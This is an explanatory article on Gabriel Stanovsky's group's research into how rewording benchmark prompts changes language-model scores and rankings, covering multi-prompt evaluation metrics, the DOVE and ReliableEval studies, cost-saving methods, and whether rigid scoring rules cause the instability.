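# Gabriel Stanovsky on benchmark scores and what they show about language models

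## The case against scoring a model with one prompt

Gabriel Stanovsky is a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who works on natural language processing. He completed his doctorate at Bar-Ilan University with Ido Dagan, did postdoctoral research in Seattle at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), and also holds a research post at AI2. Much of his earlier work concerns measurement, including a 2019 test of gender bias in machine translation, the reading-comprehension test DROP from the same year, and GENIE (2022), a leaderboard that relies on human graders.

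A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and produces more text. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, each with a scoring rule. A leaderboard ranks the models by score. Someone also has to choose the words that surround each question, such as a line introducing multiple-choice questions. This fixed wording, with a gap for the question, is called the instruction template.

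The best-known benchmarks use one template per task. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Every prompt opens with the same sentence, apart from the subject's name, and ends with "Answer:". For consistency, each subject also has five fixed worked examples. BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, also supplies a single template for each.

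Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) explained this practice in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, which introduced HELM, a suite they ran on 30 models. They wanted to compare the models themselves, so they kept everything else the same, including the prompt. They chose plain, generic prompts, hoping to steer developers towards models that respond reliably to ordinary instructions. They knew that every model's scores changed with the formatting of the prompt and with the choice and number of worked examples. OPT, a model from Meta, scored 79.1% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, when each option had its own prompt. It scored 30.2%, close to guessing, when the options appeared together as in an exam, though that version also added five worked examples. Because the format that suits one model best may not suit another, Liang and colleagues saw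 a fundamental difficulty in setting any fair standard.

Stanovsky (2024) drew a harsher conclusion in a talk that June, *On the Brittleness of Evaluation in NLP*. According to the abstract, minimal paraphrases of a prompt drastically change both models' scores and their rankings, which calls into question many recent findings about what language models do well and badly. The change in rankings matters most, because if a clumsy template lowered every model's score by ten points, the rankings would stay the same. Single-prompt evaluation (scoring every model on a task with one template) would then still serve the purpose for which HELM standardised it.

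### Ranking models under reworded instructions

The evidence for the talk comes from *State of What Art?* by Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), with Stanovsky as last author. They grant that it is unsurprising for a single template to be brittle, but to their knowledge nobody had tested this rigorously.

They took 39 tasks from three benchmarks. Ten were the tasks on which models had done worst in LMENTRY, a set of elementary language exercises such as writing a word that lacks a given letter. Fifteen came from BIG-bench Hard and fourteen from BIG-bench Lite, two selections from BIG-bench. The main experiment covered 16 open models, which anyone can download and run, with 80 million to 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A smaller trial covered four models from OpenAI.

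Stanovsky and his colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo write new templates for LMENTRY and BIG-bench Hard, starting from the originals, in three ways. They asked it to rephrase an existing template, used one prompt to have it describe the task and then write templates for it, or split this work into three separate calls with sample inputs and outputs supplied. The three methods produced 5,044 templates. A member of the group read them all and removed the incoherent and irrelevant ones, leaving 4,395, or roughly 220 per LMENTRY task and 150 per BIG-bench Hard task. A second reader checked 375 of them and agreed with the first on 95% of the LMENTRY templates and 92% of the others, so bad paraphrases are an unlikely source of the results.

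To keep the evaluation manageable, Mizrahi and colleagues ran each template on a random 100 examples of its task, which they count as about 6.5 million instances in total. The models did so badly on BIG-bench Hard that comparing them would have meant little, so for that benchmark the researchers kept only the 11 largest models and added an example of the expected answer format to every template.

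They then needed a number for how far the templates agree about which models are better. They used Kendall's *W*, a statistic devised for panels of judges who rank the same contestants. Each template counts as a judge and each model as a contestant. Let there be *m* templates and *n* models. Every template yields a ranking of the models from 1 to *n*, and the sum of the ranks that model *i* receives over all templates is *R<sub>i</sub>*. If all templates agree, the best model collects a total of *m*, the next 2*m*, and so on, and the totals lie as far apart as they can. If the rankings have nothing to do with one another, the totals bunch around their mean, R̄. *W* expresses the observed spread of the totals, *S*, as a share of the largest possible spread, *S*<sub>max</sub>:

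$$W = \frac{S}{S_{\max}}, \qquad S = \sum_{i}(R_i-\bar{R})^2, \qquad S_{\max} = \frac{m^2\,n\,(n^2-1)}{12}$$

Suppose two templates rank three models, one in the order 1, 2, 3 and the other in the order 1, 3, 2. The models' rank totals are 2, 5 and 5, their mean is 4, and the squared deviations from that mean add up to 6. The largest possible sum is 8, so *W* is 6/8, or .75. With hundreds of templates, *W* is easier to interpret because it almost equals the average rank correlation between pairs of templates.

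| Benchmark | Tasks | Templates per task | Kendall's *W* | Tasks on which scores differ significantly between templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMENTRY | 10 | about 220, generated | .271 to .540 | 10 |
| BIG-bench Hard | 15 | about 150, generated | .628 to .873 | 11 |
| BIG-bench Lite | 14 | 7 to 12, written by hand | .316 to .913 | 7 |

On the 25 tasks with generated templates, *W* ranged from .271 to .873, and a Friedman test (a check for differences that recur across the models) found significant effects of the template on 21. The rankings also disagreed on BIG-bench Lite, for which Jiuding Sun and colleagues had written templates by hand after the models were trained. This addresses the worry that scores vary only because a model saw some of the generated phrasings in training and not others.

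The two benchmarks with generated templates give very different results. Every LMENTRY task falls below .55 and every BIG-bench Hard task above .62. The ranking from one template predicts the ranking from another poorly at .27 and very well at .87. The gap may not come from the kind of task, because the BIG-bench Hard prompts also included a format example and were run on fewer models, and either could have made the rankings more stable.

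Mizrahi and colleagues also looked for the worst cases. On 15 of the 25 tasks, they found at least one pair of templates whose rankings correlate negatively, so most pairs of models change places when one template replaces the other. T0pp, an 11-billion-parameter model, ranked first of 11 on one BIG-bench Hard task and ninth after a rewording. A benchmark designer could therefore, by bad luck, pick a template that nearly reverses the order given by another. These pairs are weak evidence of how often this would happen, since 150 templates make more than 11,000 pairs and a task needs only one such pair to be among the 15. It is perhaps more surprising that ten tasks had none.

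### Small edits and small samples

Small edits to a prompt can change a score a lot. In one pair of templates asking for a word without a given letter, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's score from 54% to 12% and raised the larger Flan-T5-XL's from 19% to 81%. A user choosing between the two models would pick Flan-T5-large based on the first template and Flan-T5-XL based on the second.

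Each of these percentages appears to come from only 26 answers. Only the letter to avoid varies in this task, and all the accuracies that Mizrahi and colleagues report for such templates are, after rounding, multiples of 1/26. So Flan-T5-large apparently went from 14 correct words to 3, and Flan-T5-XL from 5 to 21. The second change is far too large for chance. But with 26 items, an accuracy near one half has a standard error of about ten percentage points, so swings of ten or fifteen points in this task need no explanation beyond chance. The task also has the lowest *W* in the study, .271, perhaps partly because it has so few items. Tasks with the full 100 examples have a standard error of about five points, which is still enough to reverse the ranking of two models of similar strength.

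The printed pair is also extreme. But even averaged over all template pairs that differ by this one verb, Flan-T5-large lost 28 points and Flan-T5-XL gained 46. Of the other 14 models, 12 moved by less than ten points. Prompt sensitivity is the amount a model's score changes across rewordings that leave the question the same. On this evidence, it seems to depend on the particular combination of model and wording, which would make a neutral template hard to find.

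A benchmark's original templates can also favor or penalize particular models. Alpaca-13B, an early open chat model, scored more than one standard deviation higher on LMENTRY's original templates than on the average paraphrase in seven of the ten tasks. On one task, Flan-T5-XXL scored almost four standard deviations below its own average with the original templates. A leaderboard built on the original wording would have overstated Alpaca's performance on most of the tasks, though on two of them it scored slightly below its own average.

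The group tested OpenAI's models only on LMENTRY, because of cost, and the results were much the same. The original template scored higher than the estimated average over paraphrases in 72.5% of the 40 combinations of model and task. For davinci, the oldest of the four models, the advantage averaged 21 points. GPT-3.5-Turbo dropped from 81% to 42% when the prompt asked for a "term" without a certain letter instead of a "word". Text-davinci-002 went from 8% to 85% on a task asking which of two words rhymes with a third when a colon replaced a comma in the prompt. Random guessing would score 50% on that task, so something other than knowledge of rhymes must have determined the score, perhaps the format of the answers.

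### Varying the layout along with the wording

Mizrahi and colleagues reworded the instruction and left the rest of the prompt mostly unchanged. A multiple-choice prompt has other arbitrary features, such as the labels on the options or the punctuation between them, and studying these one at a time cannot show whether their effects add up or cancel. Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) varied five features together in *DOVE*, a second project from Stanovsky's group, this time with IBM Research.

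They drew 100 questions from each of 78 datasets, among them the MMLU subjects and HellaSwag, for a total of 7,800. Each question then appeared with:

- six kinds of option label, from capital letters to Greek letters and keyboard symbols
- seven separators between options
- six orders of the options
- 13 phrasings of the instruction
- either no worked examples or five

Multiplied out, this gives 6,552 prompts per question and about 51 million per model. Five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters were tested on the whole set: three of Meta's Llama models, Mistral 7B, and AI2's OLMo. The published dataset contains more than 250 million outputs and took about 5,000 GPU hours to produce.

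OLMo's accuracy on HellaSwag ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt, but this range may not show sensitivity to wording. One of the option orders always puts the correct answer first, and another always puts it last. A model that strongly favored the first option would score close to 100% under one and close to 0% under the other, even if wording had no effect on it. It is uncertain whether this explains OLMo's range, but 1% is far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and a position bias would produce such a score. That bias would be a real defect, though an ordinary benchmark mostly averages it out because its correct answers are spread over all positions. The range also reflects only the highest and lowest of several thousand scores, each based on 100 questions.

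Habba and colleagues also computed averages for one feature at a time, over all settings of the other four. These averages are more telling because extreme combinations have less effect on them. Mistral's accuracy still varied by 8 points with the choice of phrasing alone. The features also affected models differently. OLMo did best with Greek letters as labels, which came third for Mistral. With the original MMLU prompt, Mistral scored more than one standard deviation above its own mean in 35 of the 57 subjects. Alpaca had similarly done better with the original wording of LMENTRY.

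Putting five worked examples in the prompt narrowed the spread of scores fairly consistently, though it stayed above 20 points on the datasets that Habba and colleagues chose to display. MMLU and HELM both supply five examples by default, so the narrower spread is the fairer guide to how far a published score on them might move. The models got some questions right under every variation of the prompt and others wrong under every one, so the instability comes from the remaining questions.

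### Newer models and the stronger claim

All these models are old. The open ones in the 2024 study date from 2021 to 2023, and OpenAI's davinci line goes back to 2020. The DOVE models are mostly from 2024 and were small even then. Habba and colleagues cite findings of the same sensitivity in large open models, but neither of the group's two datasets can show whether it persists in the systems people use now.

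In a more recent test from outside the group, *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) ran 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on three benchmarks. They changed the test questions and kept the template fixed, so the experiment is related to the group's work but does not replicate it. Replacing words with synonyms lowered MMLU scores by an average of 7.7 percentage points. Part of that loss probably reflects damage to the questions. In one of the paper's examples, about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", although the original phrase is the established name of the theory in question. Rearranging the grammar while keeping the words is a cleaner manipulation, and it lowered scores by 1.6 points.

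The MMLU ranking barely changed in either case. Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings by counting the pairs of models that stay in the same order, was .98 after the synonym changes and .99 after the grammatical ones. With 23 models there are 253 pairs, so a τ of .98 means two or three pairs changed order. On SQuAD, where the model has to find an answer in a passage, and on AMEGA, a set of clinical cases with free-form answers, τ was between .87 and .93, which means roughly 9 to 16 pairs changed order. These rankings are much steadier than any in LMENTRY. One reason must be that the MMLU scores came from over 15,000 questions and ranged from 13% to 86%, so the models were too far apart to change order easily.

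The strongest claim Mizrahi and colleagues make in the 2024 paper is that "very little can be said" about either absolute or relative performance from a single template. They have a good case for absolute scores, which moved in nearly every experiment here, often by more than the gaps over which developers compete. The original wording also favoured some models over others. For rankings, the case depends on the task. It holds for LMENTRY, but the paper's own figures show that on most of BIG-bench Hard, one template separates strong models from weak ones fairly well and fails only to order models of similar strength.

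Mizrahi and colleagues computed the *W* values separately for each task, so the values do not cover leaderboards, which usually average over many tasks. If each task has its own template, a template that lowers a model's score on one task may be offset by one that raises it on another, and the average should vary less than the individual scores. MMLU benefits less from this averaging because it uses the same opening sentence for all 57 subjects, so a model that handles that sentence badly will do so in every subject.

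Rankings of even recent models are still unreliable when their scores are close. On SQuAD, ten of the 23 models that Kostić and colleagues tested had exact-match scores between 70.8% and 77.2%. Replacing words with synonyms moved GPT-4.1-Nano from eighth place to twelfth, and changing the grammar moved GPT-OSS-120b from fourteenth to ninth.

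## How Stanovsky and colleagues would test and report models

Because a single template is unreliable, multi-prompt evaluation gives each model the same test under many variations of the prompt that preserve its meaning, and the tester then summarises the scores. Mizrahi and colleagues argue that no single summary suits everyone, because people test models for different purposes. A company building a model into one product can search for the prompt that works best and keep it, but a laboratory announcing a new model cannot know what its users will type. *Navigating the Modern Evaluation Landscape* (Choshen, Gera and colleagues, 2024), a conference tutorial that Stanovsky taught with four colleagues from IBM, likewise lists the needs of model developers separately from those of people building a targeted application or an open-ended product.

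### Choosing a score to fit the purpose

Suppose a model has accuracy *a<sub>i</sub>* on a task with template *i*, and there are *n* templates. Mizrahi and colleagues define three scores:

$$\text{MaxP} = \max_i a_i, \qquad \text{AvgP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} a_i, \qquad \text{CPS} = \text{MaxP}\times\bigl(1-(\text{MaxP}-\text{AvgP})\bigr)$$

Maximum performance (MaxP) is meant for developers who will use a single fixed prompt. Any maximum is partly luck, so they advise checking the best template on new examples. If 200 templates all had a true accuracy of 50% and each was tested on its own 100 questions, the best would score about 64% by luck alone. The effect is smaller when templates are tested on the same questions, because their chance errors are partly correlated. MaxP also tends to rise with the number of templates tried, so two models' maxima are comparable only if both were tested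 on the same templates.

Mizrahi and colleagues think laboratories should report average performance (AvgP) as standard practice when they present a new model. The combined performance score (CPS) is for someone choosing a model for a chatbot or a platform with many uses, where the model has to do well with its best template and perform consistently across templates. The factor in brackets, which they call saturation, falls as the gap between the best and the average template grows.

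Falcon-Instruct-7b, a small open model, tied for first place on LMENTRY's rhyming task with a MaxP of 0.74, but its AvgP was 0.17. The gap of 0.57 gives it a saturation of 0.43 and a CPS of about 0.32. A hypothetical model with a MaxP of 0.60 and an AvgP of 0.55 would have a CPS of 0.57. The hypothetical model is the better choice for almost anyone except a developer who will find Falcon's best prompt and never change it.

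Oddly, however, CPS can fall when MaxP rises. Mizrahi and colleagues liken it to F1, a standard score that combines two measures of accuracy, but F1 never falls when one of its measures rises. For a given average, CPS peaks when MaxP equals (1 + AvgP)/2, which is 0.585 for Falcon. If Falcon's best template had scored 0.60 instead of 0.74, with the same average, its CPS would have risen from 0.32 to 0.34. Anyone choosing a model is better off looking at MaxP and AvgP separately.

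The choice of score changed the model rankings in the 2024 study. On the vast majority of tasks, the top three models under the original template were not the top three by average or maximum score. On LMENTRY, models built on Meta's LLaMA matched those built on Google's T5 when each had its best template, but had lower average scores because they did extremely badly on many of the paraphrased templates.

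### ReliableEval

Mizrahi and colleagues used a couple of hundred templates per task but didn't say how many a tester needs. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Stanovsky's group, proposes a procedure for finding that number.

They start from the set *S* of all meaning-preserving variations of a benchmark's prompts. A model has a score *f*(*s*) under each variation *s*. If every variation is equally likely, the score is a random quantity with a mean and a variance:

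$$\mu_1=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S} f(s), \qquad \mu_2=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\bigl(f(s)-\mu_1\bigr)^2$$

A single-prompt benchmark reports one value of *f* and treats it as a fact about the whole set. Nobody can run the whole set, since the possible paraphrases alone are too many to list, so the tester has to estimate both quantities from a sample. Lior and colleagues call an evaluation with *n* random variations reliable if, for the mean and for the variance,

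$$P\bigl(|\hat{\mu}_k-\mu_k|>\epsilon\bigr)<\delta$$

where the hat marks the estimate from the sample. The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose the error margin ε and the permitted chance of error δ. They suggest 0.01 and 0.1, so that the estimate is within one percentage point at least nine times in ten. Claims to have the best model often rest on a lead of a few points.
2. Decide what may vary. For multiple-choice tests they varied the same features as DOVE, apart from the worked examples.
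3. Run one reference model on 100 random variations and treat its mean and variance over those 100 as the true values. For each *n* up to 100, take subsets of *n* variations and record how far their means and variances fall from the true values. The required number is the smallest *n* for which the 95th percentile of these deviations is no more than 0.01.
4. Run every model on that many random variations and report the distribution of scores, preferably as a box plot showing the median and the middle half of the scores.

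The 95th percentile makes step 3 a little stricter than the definition, because it allows the margin to fail one time in twenty instead of one in ten.

Lior and colleagues tried this on five models from 2024 and 2025, with Llama-3.3-70B as the reference. The tests were MMLU, GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions with free-form answers). The table shows each model's mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across variations in brackets. The standard deviations were converted from the variances in their figure and matched to the models in the order of the figure's labels.

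| Model | GPQA-Diamond | SimpleQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% (3.0) | 47% (1.7) | 85% (under 1) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% (3.2) | 27% (1.0) | 79% (1.4) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% (7.1) | 37% (1.4) | 75% (5.6) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43% (2.0) | 37% (7.0) | 86% (under 1) |
| Grok-3 | 47% (1.7) | 43% (1.4) | 86% (1.0) |

Lior and colleagues conclude from the overlap between the box plots that there is often no definitive winner and that a tester could pick a prompt to suggest a particular ranking. That is fair for MMLU, where three models have means within a point of each other. On GPQA-Diamond, though, Grok-3 leads Claude by four points on average. If their scores varied independently and followed a normal distribution, Claude would come out ahead on about one prompt in fifteen. A dishonest tester could search for such a prompt, but few honest testers would pick one by accident.

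A normal approximation, which is not part of the paper, gives a rough number of prompt variations a model needs. Estimating a mean to within 0.01 nine times in ten takes about 1.645² × variance / 0.01² prompts. On GPQA-Diamond, that is about 8 prompts for Grok-3, with a variance of 0.0003, and about 138 for DeepSeek-V3, with a variance of 0.0051.

### Weak points of the procedure

Step 3 cannot return 138, because the reference run stops at 100. It also underestimates the number of prompts needed well before that point. The subsets come from the same 100 runs that define the true values, so their deviations must shrink to zero as *n* approaches 100, however variable the model is. By the same approximation, step 3 would return about 67 for a reference model as variable as DeepSeek-V3, although the 95th-percentile rule would require nearly 200 independent prompts. A longer reference run would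 fix this but cost more, and Lior and colleagues already list the cost of the reference run among the method's limitations.

The number of variations also depends on which model is the reference. Lior and colleagues found that models converge at different rates on the same test, yet the procedure applies one model's number to all of them. Llama-3.3-70B has a variance of 0.0010 on GPQA-Diamond, so step 3 would give roughly 28 variations. With 28 variations, the estimate for DeepSeek-V3 would fall within about 2.2 points of its true mean nine times in ten, which is more than twice the intended margin. A tester could reduce this risk by choosing a reference that varies at least as much as the models under test. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, needed at least as many variations as the larger Llama model, so its number was a safe upper bound for that model.

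A margin of 0.01 is almost useless for the variance. Every variance in the study is 0.0051 or less, so an estimate of zero, which is what a single prompt gives, would be within the margin for every model. The margin would be of some use if it applied to the standard deviation, which is in the same units as the scores.

Some of the variation in the table probably has little to do with wording. For SimpleQA, Lior and colleagues drew a fresh 1,000 of the roughly 4,000 questions with each variation, which alone would produce a variance of about 0.0002. Four of the five models have variances between 0.0001 and 0.0003, and only Claude's 0.0049 clearly needs another explanation. The GPQA questions stayed the same, but with only 198 of them, random changes in individual answers between runs could produce a variance of up to 0.0013 even if no template were better than another. Only DeepSeek-V3 exceeds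 that. GPT-4o also ran at a temperature of 1, which makes its answers vary even when the prompt is identical. The strong evidence of sensitivity to the prompt as a whole therefore comes from particular pairings of model and benchmark, such as DeepSeek-V3 with MMLU, where chance would produce little variance because there are 5,700 questions.

The margin also doesn't cover the choice of questions. GPQA has so few that even an exact mean over all wordings would have a standard error of about 3.5 points as an estimate of how a model does on questions like these. On a small benchmark, adding questions may therefore improve the estimate more than adding wordings. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, treats prompt sensitivity as one source of error alongside the sampling of questions, randomness in the output and disagreement between raters. It uses generalizability theory, a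 branch of the statistics of testing, to work out how many questions and raters are needed to reach a target reliability.

Lior and colleagues also assume that all variations are equally likely because every variation preserves the meaning. They note that later work could use other distributions. People rarely label options with Roman numerals, though, and many make typing errors or add background that no paraphrase list contains. The average over *S* covers only the variations the tester thought to include, so it is only as close to ordinary use as that list.

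### Keeping the cost down

Large-scale testing is expensive. Habba and colleagues put the cost of creating DOVE at more than $25,000 on a commercial cloud. ReliableEval cost $60 to $420 per commercially hosted model, with the reference model costing the most.

Estimating the average, however, need not take more computation than an ordinary test. When Mizrahi and colleagues tested OpenAI's models, they put each question in a randomly chosen paraphrase of the template and scored the whole set, so one pass sampled many templates. They repeated this 20 times to make the estimate more stable, but a single pass also gives an unbiased estimate. A laboratory could do this now with a list of templates and its existing budget.

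Writing the templates also takes little work, since GPT-3.5-Turbo can paraphrase them and removing its faulty paraphrases hardly changed the rankings by MaxP, AvgP or CPS. The correlation between the rankings before and after filtering averaged between .95 and .99, leaving out one task with a faulty scoring script. Each task had well over a hundred templates. One bad paraphrase would carry more weight among the eight or so that ReliableEval might recommend for a model whose scores vary little between prompts, but checking eight prompts by hand takes only a minute.

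Habba, Dahan, Lior and Stanovsky also released a tool, PromptSuite, in 2025. It splits a prompt into parts such as the instruction, the worked examples and the question, and generates variations of each part. It works for many kinds of task, whereas DOVE covers only multiple-choice questions. The group has since applied PromptSuite to safety tests.

Estimating the whole distribution of scores takes more ingenuity. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, borrowed a model from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare pupils who answered different questions. In its simplest form, the chance that a model answers question *j* correctly under template *i* is

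$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

where θ*<sub>i</sub>* measures how well the template suits the model and β*<sub>j</sub>* how hard the question is. The tester runs a small, balanced sample of template–question pairs, fits the parameters and uses them to fill in the missing results. More elaborate versions also use features of the template's text. With 100 templates on MMLU, the method estimated the distribution accurately for the price of two to four single-prompt runs.

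Maia Polo and colleagues read percentiles off the distribution for different users. The median describes typical performance, the 95th percentile what an expert prompt writer might achieve, and the 5th what a novice might get. The 95th percentile is also more reliable than MaxP, which keeps rising as the tester adds templates. However, extreme percentiles need more data than the median. The simple version of the method also assumes that a good template helps on every question, which is doubtful if the effect of wording depends on the question. Lior and colleagues object that the method relies on right-or-wrong marking and so suits generated text poorly, although Maia Polo and colleagues describe an extension to graded scores.

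Their own results limit the case against single prompts. Within individual MMLU subjects, scores under the best and worst of the 100 templates typically differed by about 10 points for most of the 15 open models they tested. But when scores were averaged over all 57 subjects, the spread was small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first under every template. One template would therefore have been enough to identify the top model on a broad leaderboard with a clear leader.

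### Finding a good prompt

A developer who wants MaxP needs the winning template as well as its score. To find it, Mizrahi and colleagues tried every template on 10 examples, the best 100 on another 10, and the best 10 on the rest. The second cut is risky because it can easily eliminate the best template when it relies on so few examples. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the ranking of prompts was highly unstable on small evaluation budgets, and that the top prompt often changed with the test conditions.

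Habba and colleagues used DOVE to compare ways of searching for a good prompt. Keeping the best prompt seen so far became reliable only after tens of millions of samples. They did better by choosing each feature separately, taking the label style with the best average score over all other settings, then the best separator, and so on. This works because every observation helps estimate the effect of every feature, while a complete prompt's score depends only on its own few trials. A linear regression on the features did about equally well.

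Adaptive methods save further effort by dropping weak candidates early. In *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2025) use each result to decide which method to test next and on which example, since a few samples are often enough to identify a clearly bad setting. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) takes a similar approach to prompts that must satisfy several goals, and its method consistently did better than testing all candidates equally on the same budget.

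Habba and colleagues also recommend adding worked examples to the prompt where possible, because these narrow the spread of scores. The benefit was minimal on Social IQa, a test of reasoning about social situations, and on the law questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The advice is good for a developer with a fixed prompt but more doubtful for a laboratory reporting a new model, because few users include five worked examples with their question, and the steadier score may not reflect how they use the model.

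### Who reports several prompts

Some researchers have taken up the practice. *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) uses several sets of prompt templates to test faster ways of generating text on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The templates in one set differ only in single words or characters. Because the paper is about misleading evaluation, one would expect it to vary the prompts.

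The large laboratories and main leaderboards show little sign of following these recommendations. In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues noted that the reports on GPT-4, Gemini, PaLM and LLaMA did not disclose the prompt templates used, possibly to keep them out of training data. A year later, Lior and colleagues found that many evaluators still relied on one arbitrary prompt, often while admitting that this was flawed. Others have tried to agree on a better single format. OLMES, a standard from AI2, specifies the prompt's layout in detail so that results are reproducible, but Habba and colleagues point out that it may penalise models that happen to do badly with that layout.

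Testers have adopted repeated runs of the same question more readily. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, call 32 runs per problem a common choice for AIME, a mathematics competition with few questions. They give more runs to the problems a model solves about half the time, where the outcome is least certain, and this cut the variance of the score by 13% to 34% on average for the same amount of computation. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, divide a fixed budget between testing more tasks and repeating some of them. Repeating a question averages out the randomness in a model's answers but leaves the wording fixed. A tester who already does 32 runs per problem could use a different template for each run, and so average over both wording and randomness without adding runs.

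## Is the instability in the models or in the scoring?

A benchmark score depends on the scoring method as well as the prompt. Most benchmarks use rule-based scoring, in which a program compares the answer with the correct string, extracts the answer with a pattern, or ignores the written answer and checks which option the model gives the highest probability. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such rules create much of the prompt sensitivity that Stanovsky and others have reported. On their account, a reworded prompt leads the model to express the same answer in a different form, which a rigid rule then marks wrong. They also found the reported sensitivity hard to reconcile with the models' training on tasks phrased in many different ways.

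### Replacing the rules with a judge

Hua and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks. They used 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. The multiple-choice templates labelled the options with letters or numbers and asked for answers in different forms. One asked for "I have chosen option" followed by the label, while another simply ended in "Response:". The researchers scored the answers by rule where a rule existed, and also with a model judge. The judge is a language model that receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and decides whether the two answers match.

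On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, rule-based scoring gave Gemma-2 between 25% and 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90% and the standard deviation was half a point. Guessing among four options yields 25%, so under the worst template, the rule gave a model that could answer nine questions in ten a score no better than chance. Rankings were also more stable with the judge. Under the rule, switching the labels from letters to numbers could reverse the order of the four open models. Over all pairs of templates, the average rank correlation among these models rose from 0.30 with the rule to 0.92 with the judge.

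The paper also gives 0.17 as the range of Gemma-2's accuracy under the judge, which cannot be right. Twelve values with a standard deviation of 0.005 can have a range of at most 0.005 × √24, or about 0.025, which occurs when one is high, one is low and the other ten are midway between them. The figure is probably a misprint for 0.017.

The table shows the average rank correlation between templates under each method. The last column comes from a separate check in which three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

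| Benchmark | Models ranked | Rule-based scoring | Model judge | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (novels and film scripts) | 1 open, 3 commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH (competition problems) | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
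| SimpleQA | all 7 | no rule available | 0.81 | 88% |

On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the rule compared the probabilities that the model gave to the options, whereas the judge assessed the model's written answers. The improvement on these benchmarks shows that option probabilities can be a poor guide to what a model would answer, which is a different fault from marking correct answers wrong.

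NarrativeQA and MATH test the original claim more directly, because the rule and the judge both mark written answers. The NarrativeQA rule counts the words an answer shares with the reference, so "Fifty years" gets half marks when the reference is "50 years". Replacing this rule with the judge raised the correlation from 0.59 to 0.87 (the paper's text gives the lower figure as 0.40). The MATH rule simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, and using the judge instead did not change the rankings. So a careful rule does as well as a judge, at least where answers are formulas.

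Hua and colleagues also tested two older models, closer in age to those in the 2024 study by Stanovsky's group. The standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 14 points to 2, so recent improvements in the models don't fully explain the stability.

### Scores below chance

Mizrahi and colleagues scored BIG-bench answers by exact string matching, which they called "somewhat strict" but fair, and LMENTRY answers with the official marking script. Some of the scores are too low to be explained by ignorance. Asked which of two words is longer, a model that knew nothing about word length would get half right by guessing, but GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 4%. It scored 70% once the prompt put the two words in quotation marks.

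Suppose a rule can read a share *r* of a model's answers, and a share *q* of those are correct. If the rule marks everything else wrong, the score is

$$s = r \times q$$

With *k* options, a model that only guesses has *q* = 1/*k*. If a model does at least as well as guessing on the answers that the rule can read, *r* is at most *k* × *s*. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 4%, so under this assumption the script could read at most 8% of its answers. Otherwise, the model must have understood the question and systematically picked the shorter word, which is hard to believe of a model that scored 70% after a change of punctuation. The same reasoning applies to text-davinci-002's 8% on the two-option rhyming task.

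Unreadable answers may also help explain why rankings were steadier on BIG-bench Hard than on LMENTRY, because every BIG-bench Hard prompt includes an example of the answer format, which should make answers easier for a program to read. But LMENTRY tasks such as writing a word without a given letter have no chance level, so it is unknown how much of the variation there comes from unreadable answers.

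In DOVE, Habba and colleagues used a program that scored each response as the option closest to it in meaning, rather than requiring an exact match, so an oddly worded answer could still be marked correct. The program assigned an option even to useless responses, so a model that wrote only gibberish should have scored around 25% on HellaSwag. OLMo's 1% therefore fits a position bias better than a problem with format. But the matching program could have created such a bias. If it settled ties in favour of the first option, for instance, every unreadable response would have counted as a choice of that option. DOVE includes the full text of every response, so anyone could check by reading what OLMo wrote under its worst prompts.

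### What remains after better marking

Even with a judge, the rankings of the four open models on GPQA-Diamond had a correlation of only 0.50 between templates. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, and 0.50 corresponds to about two such swaps. Adding the three commercial models raised the correlation to 0.90, probably because they were too far ahead for wording to close the gap. Someone choosing among the small models would still have seen them ranked differently under different templates.

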